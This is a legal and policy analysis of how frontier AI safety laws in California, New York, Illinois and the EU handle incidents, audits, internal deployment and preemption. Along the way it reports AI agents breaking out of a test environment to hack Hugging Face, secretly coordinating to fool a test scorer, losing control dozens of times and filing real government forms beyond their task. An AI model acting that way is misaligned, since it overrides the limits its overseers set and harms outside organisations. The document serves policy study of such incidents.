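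Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protection and the duty to file a disclosure statement begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

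The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports any important departures from the law's requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Since the law requires the company to comply with its own framework, the audit should show whether it did what it promised. But the auditor's task is to check compliance, so the audit need not show whether the promises were adequate.

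Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. That is probably right for the definitions and the framework, which are nearly identical across the three laws. A company can also meet the different deadlines by following the shortest one.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", regardless of their developers' revenue. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, and a developer can argue that a model above it should not be included.

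Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, maintain adequate cyber-security and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. SB 53 mostly requires a company to have a plan and follow it, whereas the AI Act also requires it to reduce the risk. The AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

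A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories give the AI Office a general framework and a detailed report on each model, but they publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. European officials can therefore learn more than Californian officials can, but the public may learn less.

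| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 (presumption) |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
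| Main documents | Public framework and release report | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and audit report | Framework and model report for the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through the EU whistleblower directive |
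| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code provides for outside evaluation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million (0.005% of revenue), while the European maximum is $600 million (3%). The Californian fine might still embarrass the company, but it would hardly affect its budget.

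### What the laws have produced so far

The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws required it, as SB 53's preamble acknowledges. The main change is that California can now fine a large developer for ignoring its framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores suggest that the frameworks could be improved, but SB 53 would accept a poor framework as long as it addressed the required subjects.

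The first prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and so SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in hacking. The group said that the framework required safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

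This dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, since unclear drafting gives them a defence. But if the attorney general sued, a court could decide what the framework means. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes also covers only a company's statements, not a failure to follow its framework.

Incident reports are harder to assess because they are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized yearly summaries starting on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. As of November 2026, outsiders could not tell how many critical incidents developers had reported in California, if any. No fine under SB 53 had become public by then.

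The figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI came from a subpoena Bonta issued under his general powers. If SB 53's reporting duty had covered these events, the state would already have known about them. The reported claims in his November lawsuit also rest on older laws.

California can still influence how developers report. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have copied much of the law's text, so a useful Californian practice, such as a detailed incident form, could spread easily.

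### Models that never leave the company

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper warned that these laws were weakest where a developer uses its own models internally. A company often removes safeguards for its staff, for example by giving researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. It may also let the model change code, start training runs or direct other models. Customers, journalists and rival companies normally notice when a public model behaves badly, but they never see an internal one.

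Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. The company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines "extensively." A team could go gradually from occasional experiments to relying on the model for most of its programming without the company ever agreeing that extensive use had begun.

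Models can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to more tools in February. By March it may be much more capable. If the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. That summary won't include the underlying test data, and officials can't independently verify it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

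New York's register helps officials identify which companies to watch, but it doesn't list the models those companies use internally. A power to demand documents would help only if officials knew what to ask for. Kwon and Casper found the same problem in a federal bill that would let the Energy Department obtain a developer's code, training data and weights.

The European rules are broader on paper. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals, the explanatory notes before the legal text, treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would bring most internally deployed models under the act, but that may be too confident. The same recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, it also states that the definition of a general-purpose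 model excludes models used for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could describe much of its internal work as research.

Kwon and Casper point out that even if the act applies, the code of practice requires the detailed model report only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly see the general framework. It could still learn of serious incidents, because the code's duty to report them covers the model's entire life cycle.

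Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, and the law partly addresses their complaint about verification. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could compare a company's summaries with its real assessments. But a yearly audit is slow for systems that change daily, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only three days.

### Which incidents count

The Hugging Face attack could stay out of SB 53's reporting system without any developer hiding it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The law's definitions mostly support the conclusion that it did not apply. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require physical injury, and nobody was physically injured. The models' behaviour did resemble a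 catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The deception category is less clear, because it requires no injury. The agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and they were trying to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for deliberately provoked behaviour might not apply. Bonta could argue that agents able to coordinate an attack on a real company demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that breaking out of an isolated environment isn't the same as deceiving its staff, and that stealing four code repositories falls far short of a billion-dollar loss. There is a reasonable argument for reporting, but a company's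 lawyers could easily advise against it.

If the attack had counted, OpenAI could easily have met the deadlines, because it announced its involvement a day after tracing the attack to its agents. A report could have been more useful earlier in the month, when responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. Under a 72-hour deadline, officials might have learned of this around the time the tests resumed on 7 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen after the attack ended. But this earlier event hurt nobody, so whether any of the state laws would have required a report would again depend on the category for deception.

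Anthropic's intrusions into three outside organisations raise the same difficulty, as none of them is known to have injured anyone. The state laws also don't require a developer to tell the victim, so a developer could comply fully and leave a hacked company to discover the intrusion itself. OpenAI took 30 days to inform Australia about the Medicare break-in, which is longer than any of the state deadlines, but those deadlines are for reports to American officials.

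The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the American one because harm to one person is enough, so a death caused by a chatbot could qualify. The Hugging Face attack may still not qualify, because it did not permanently disrupt critical infrastructure and a court might not regard stolen credentials as serious harm to property. If the datasets contained personal information, the authorities could consider whether the intrusion breached data protection rights.

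The code of practice is more helpful because it expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI signed the code, but it could argue that the act doesn't cover the main model involved, which it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to bring within the rules if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. The act also excludes testing before release, though not testing "in real world conditions". The drafters probably never considered whether a supposedly isolated test becomes a real-world test when the agents escape.

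Near misses are the largest omission. Suppose an agent under test obtains a hospital's master password and a monitoring tool stops it a minute later. Nobody is hurt and no equipment fails, so the event does not meet the EU's general definition of a reportable incident. It meets the American one only if the agent deceived its developer in the required way. Regulators and other companies running similar tests would still want to know about it.

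Aviation has a better system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. AI developers could report escapes in a similar way. A competent office could handle reports of the 80 or so losses of control at OpenAI, though an unlimited duty to report might produce too many trivial alerts. A sensible rule might require developers to file a report within 72 hours whenever an agent reaches an outsider's system without permission, and to submit a quarterly list of escapes that remained inside the company.

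In August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could" bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means the requirement would cover near misses. But the quoted text requires monitoring, not reporting, and it might not cover an agent that broke a company's server without exposing confidential information.

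### Objections to disclosure

A common criticism of transparency laws is that officials can read about a danger but cannot stop it, and the three state laws are open to it. If a developer warned California that its next test might get out of control, SB 53 would not let the Office of Emergency Services postpone the test. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases when it amended the RAISE Act. But the states kept their other legal powers, and an attorney general could use a report as evidence to seek an injunction under consumer law. The European Commission can act without seeking an injunction. It can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

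Disclosure laws can also produce documents that contain little useful information. SB 53 allows a developer to describe its "approach" to a subject, and a firm that fears a fine will prefer vague descriptions to precise ones. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives officials slightly better grounds for rejecting vague answers. An auditor would help more, if the framework contained claims specific enough to check. Legislatures could also require a few standard facts, such as how many times agents had left their test environment and how long the company took to notice. Companies would find it hard to report these figures vaguely, and readers could compare them easily.

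Developers have a more serious objection about security. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could teach someone to cause the same escape, and a file on the weaknesses of unreleased models would be valuable to foreign spies. The state laws allow a company to leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

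These protections are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the company's honesty. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted document but not to hand it over, so an official who suspects that a company has cited "cybersecurity" to hide something embarrassing may need a subpoena. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed allows redactions even in the copy of the audit report that officials can request. Confidential reports to government do not need the same redactions as public ones. A legislature could let a few officials with security clearance read the whole document and give everyone else the redacted version.

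The cost to smaller firms is a weak objection to the present laws. A start-up that has not used the computing power needed to train a frontier model has no duties under the state laws, and one with less than $500 million in revenue escapes most of them. But the revenue threshold could also exempt a dangerous developer from most duties. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model more dangerous than its rivals' and still count as small because it had not started selling anything. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but none of the three states could fine it for failing to do so. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies might become dangerous, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. A test based on spending or on a model's abilities would be harder to administer than one based on revenue,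 but it would be a better guide to the danger.

### The First Amendment

A company could argue that these laws compel it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to say in his advertisements that clients who lost might owe court costs. Under that decision, a state can usually require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. In 2018 the court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres tell women about state-funded abortions.

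A model's release date and supported languages are plainly ordinary commercial facts, as are the time and place of an accident. Requirements to assess risk are easier to challenge in court, because a developer must judge how likely its product is to contribute to a catastrophe, and experts disagree sharply about that. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, ruled that two state reporting laws that also called for judgments were probably unconstitutional. One required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The other required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

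Keeping the reports confidential would not necessarily save SB 53, because the children's law involved reports to the state, not to the public. California's better argument is about what the reports cover. The earlier laws pressed companies to take positions on which lawful speech was harmful, which could influence what people were able to read. A report on whether an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers describes how a product behaves. The distinction is less clear for a model that explains how to make a biological weapon, because the danger is in what the model writes, but a state has an unusually strong interest in preventing such an attack.

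In December 2025 xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That is encouraging for SB 53, though training data is a more factual subject than the chance of a catastrophe.

A successful challenge might remove only part of SB 53, because the law has a severability clause that keeps its other provisions in force if a court strikes one down. California could lose the public risk summaries and still require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and take complaints through an anonymous channel. For break-ins during tests, the incident reports matter more than the summaries, but only if the legislature changes the definition of an incident to include such break-ins.

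## Apply, amend or replace existing law

California's legislature could add a sentence or two to SB 53 so that its definition of an incident includes break-ins. Some people think even that is unnecessary because courts and regulators already have the laws they need. Others would make similar small amendments to hacking and liability law, and still others want Congress to write a new statute for frontier developers.

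### Relying on the law as it stands

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours generally applicable law, which prohibits a harm such as fraud regardless of the technology used. Legislatures don't have to rewrite such laws whenever technology changes. In a 2024 notice that Cato cites, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, referred firms to the rules they already had to follow and created no new duties for AI. Courts have likewise punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases an AI system had invented.

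On 19 September, President Trump suggested that the existing criminal and civil justice system could handle bad behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). David Sacks also thinks AI companies are already liable. Relying on existing law requires no vote in Congress and no new agency, and it leaves each company free to find the cheapest way to avoid harm.

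But in Cato's examples somebody is clearly responsible. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, and a brokerage must supervise its staff and tools. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have approved the attack on Hugging Face. Cato acknowledges that some existing rules may not fit AI, but it worries mainly about rules that are too strict. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator suspends some rules for selected companies, usually for a limited time. A sandbox does not help when a rule is too weak because it requires intent and nobody had that intent.

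### Amending the law where it fails

Hawley would change the state of mind that hacking law requires of developers, and Weil would often remove the need to prove carelessness. The draft CLAIM Act is closer to Weil's position. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the Act would make developers liable when an AI system does something harmful that would be unlawful if a person did it, and would leave state law in place.

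An amendment to hacking law can replace the one element that nobody can prove and keep everything else, including 40 years of court decisions on what counts as hacking. It is also easier to reverse than a new agency.

Legislators tend to write amendments with the last accident in mind. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a different kind of accident, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August.

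The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. If the form was open to the public, a court might find no unauthorised access, in which case Hawley's bill would not apply. Nobody seems to have suffered a loss worth suing over. Congress could prohibit this conduct too, but the next agent may do something legislators have not foreseen, so amendments are better suited to familiar harms such as hacking.

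### A statute for large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes a statute that would apply to companies rather than to models or their uses. It begins with the weaknesses of regulating either of those. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer about each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the threshold.

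Training operations are also hard to count. A company might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and legislators would have to decide whether to count those operations. If states decided differently, California's law might cover a model that New York's does not.

Rules about uses can be even more burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that could affect someone's access to jobs, loans or important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules for users also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users can rarely detect the flaw.

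Their sample text instead covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law similarly regulates banks as whole companies, because financial products change quickly and one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines change much less after manufacture, so regulators can approve them one at a time. A rule for the whole company can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen training method, an employee who sabotages safety checks, or hundreds of small models working together.

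This approach would have covered OpenAI's July tests. It would also cover a start-up with no sales once its research spending was high enough.

Spending is still only a rough measure of danger. A company that cheaply copied a rival's model through distillation could have the same hacking abilities without being subject to the duties. Accountants could also argue over which research counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what a covered company would have to do, so supporters of disclosure and supporters of licensing could both adopt their trigger without settling the harder dispute between them.

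Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed some of the missing duties. Her framework includes enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. OpenAI also called for national rules in September 2026. Large developers have a commercial reason to want such rules, because one national rulebook costs less to follow than 50 state ones and they can afford audits more easily than new rivals.

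The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require model cards (short technical descriptions) and risk-management frameworks, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It also provides for independent assessments and incident reports. The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, but coverage also depends on substantial research spending, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committees the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

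A new statute could leave the public less protected if Congress replaced strong state laws with weak federal duties. It could also lock in rules that do not suit later models.

### What agencies can do without Congress

An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to find new powers in old statutes. For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still consider an agency's view, and they must respect discretion that a statute clearly gives the agency.

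If the FTC declared it unfair to release a frontier model without an outside safety test, a court would decide for itself whether doing so met the legal standard for unfairness. It could disagree with the FTC even if the agency's reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright*'s effect on export control is less certain because the decision interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, and most of that act does not apply to BIS. A court might therefore have more room to accept the bureau's view that using a model remotely is an export.

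The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to ambitious rules. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. A national licensing scheme for AI models would face the same objection. Mark and Scher warn that even if Congress authorises such a scheme, ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

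Agencies can take less ambitious steps, such as enforcing existing statutes case by case, negotiating with developers, deciding what the government buys and publishing voluntary standards. If courts allowed it, the president could also use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to demand incident reports, as Biden used it to demand test results.

### Free speech and bans on research

Even Congress has limited power to restrict AI research. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also distinguish between requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model and making AI research secret.

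They classify an approval requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which is a licence for speech with procedural protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and prove that the film was not protected speech. Congress could place similar duties on an AI regulator.

A law that stopped researchers from publishing their findings would be much harder to defend. Courts presume such a ban is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1971 the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after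 similar material appeared elsewhere.

The judge in the *Progressive* case relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret. Mark and Scher consider that act a reasonable precedent for AI. However, AI researchers disagree about whether a better training method would lead to a catastrophe, while nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. AI researchers also publish much of their work before any official could classify it.

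A requirement to keep agents on an isolated network during hacking tests would raise far fewer problems, because it regulates what a company does and leaves it free to publish its results. A ban on training new models, such as the one Florida wants, is harder to classify. A developer could argue that training is necessary to produce speech, and the state could answer that it is regulating the operation of computers.

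### What preemption would remove

Federal law displaces state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. A president cannot override state law alone. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, instead told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

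In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement saying that federal law would impliedly preempt state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, that conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. EPIC has the better argument, because a policy statement is only an agency's opinion and courts decide for themselves whether two laws conflict. Still, a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a court decides it. Colorado replaced its act in May while facing suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

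Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. But a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed a three-year ban on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected, and one of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

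The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, is a useful example of what this would remove. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Large developers would publish safety plans, which section 9(b) would probably prevent Utah from requiring.
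- They would report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, which it would also prevent.
- Some chatbot companies would publish child-protection plans, which would probably survive because the FRONTIER Act preserves state protections for minors.
- Whistleblowers could sue, which might survive because section 9(b) does not list whistleblowing.

As introduced, the act would therefore threaten the main disclosure duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would preserve generally applicable law, so families could still sue for negligence and Bonta could continue his case against OpenAI.

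On 19 November Trahan proposed turning section 9(b) into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. It would not be clear which law was more protective if, for example, Congress required developers to report a few kinds of incident within three days and Utah required them to report many kinds within 15. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, but a developer might then face the same mixture of duties as before.

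Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states. He points out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed for the check. This argument is good for online safety rules but less persuasive for the frontier laws, which are similar to one another. CCIA also estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions.

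### The federal task forces

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which would be until 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or about two weeks later if it began when the members adopted their charter.

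Clayton's first priority is incident reporting. The Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. At its first formal meeting, it put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-security agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

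No statute obviously requires a developer to obey the Force's instruction. Michael could not carry out his threat of export controls alone, because the Commerce Department administers them. Clayton said on 17 October that if a company's product hacks a website, "you are responsible". This shows how the administration would like the law to work, but it does not change what a prosecutor must prove. According to MeriTalk, Clayton also said the Force was considering mandatory reports.

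The Force is also setting deadlines for September's voluntary accord. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House said that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the controls should keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". The controls address the right problem after the summer's break-ins, but each company appears to choose its own auditor and no penalty has been announced.

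The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced on 5 November. An internal memo of 13 October gives it six functions, including coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions and company compliance. The new task force also takes over the work of the department's January task force, so the same body will help enforce the law against AI companies and challenge state laws that regulate them.

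The memo focuses on foreign governments, criminal groups and companies that engage in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It gives prosecutors no guidance on how to treat a break-in that nobody intended. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges, which could slow cases down, according to National Law Review.

### What the November elections changed

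Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, taking at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. From January they will control congressional committees and be able to subpoena developers and officials. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

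A new law is less certain to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Republicans may defy Trump after such a heavy defeat, or Trump may change his mind. National Law Review, however, warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Its forecast is safer because Democrats are divided over licensing and liability, and Trump has so far opposed binding rules.

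WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) concludes that the elections have made broad federal preemption of state AI laws unlikely. It also predicts more lawsuits from state attorneys general, after Democrats took five of those offices from Republicans. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will join the House.

### Gaps and the smallest changes that would close them

This table leaves out undecided questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, because a court may still answer them in a claimant's favour.

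| Gap | Smallest legal change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a computer and no human intended it | Make developers and operators liable under hacking law if they had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards | Somebody must define reasonable safeguards, or companies will lack fair notice |
| A business loses data or income but suffers no physical damage | Let third parties recover losses from an agent's conduct that would be wrongful in a person | Careful developers would sometimes have to pay |
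| An accident costs more than the developer owns | Require insurance or a shared compensation fund | Premiums, and insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks |
| Incident laws miss most break-ins and near misses that injure nobody | Add any unauthorised access to an outside system, with a 72-hour deadline | More reports for officials to read |
| A developer need not tell an organisation that its agent broke in | Require prompt notice to the victim | Early notices may be wrong, and developers give victims evidence to use in court |
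| Outsiders cannot learn enough to bring a case | Require developers to keep test records and show regulators the full versions | Record-keeping, and a risk of leaked secrets |
| A heavily funded developer with little revenue escapes most state duties | Add a threshold based on AI spending | Disputes over which spending counts |
| No American regulator can suspend a dangerous internal test | Pass a federal statute that sets containment rules and allows short suspensions with prompt court review | Expert staff, delayed research and some mistaken suspensions |
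| British regulators cannot inspect an unreleased model | Give the AI Security Institute power to demand access | Developers may move their testing abroad |
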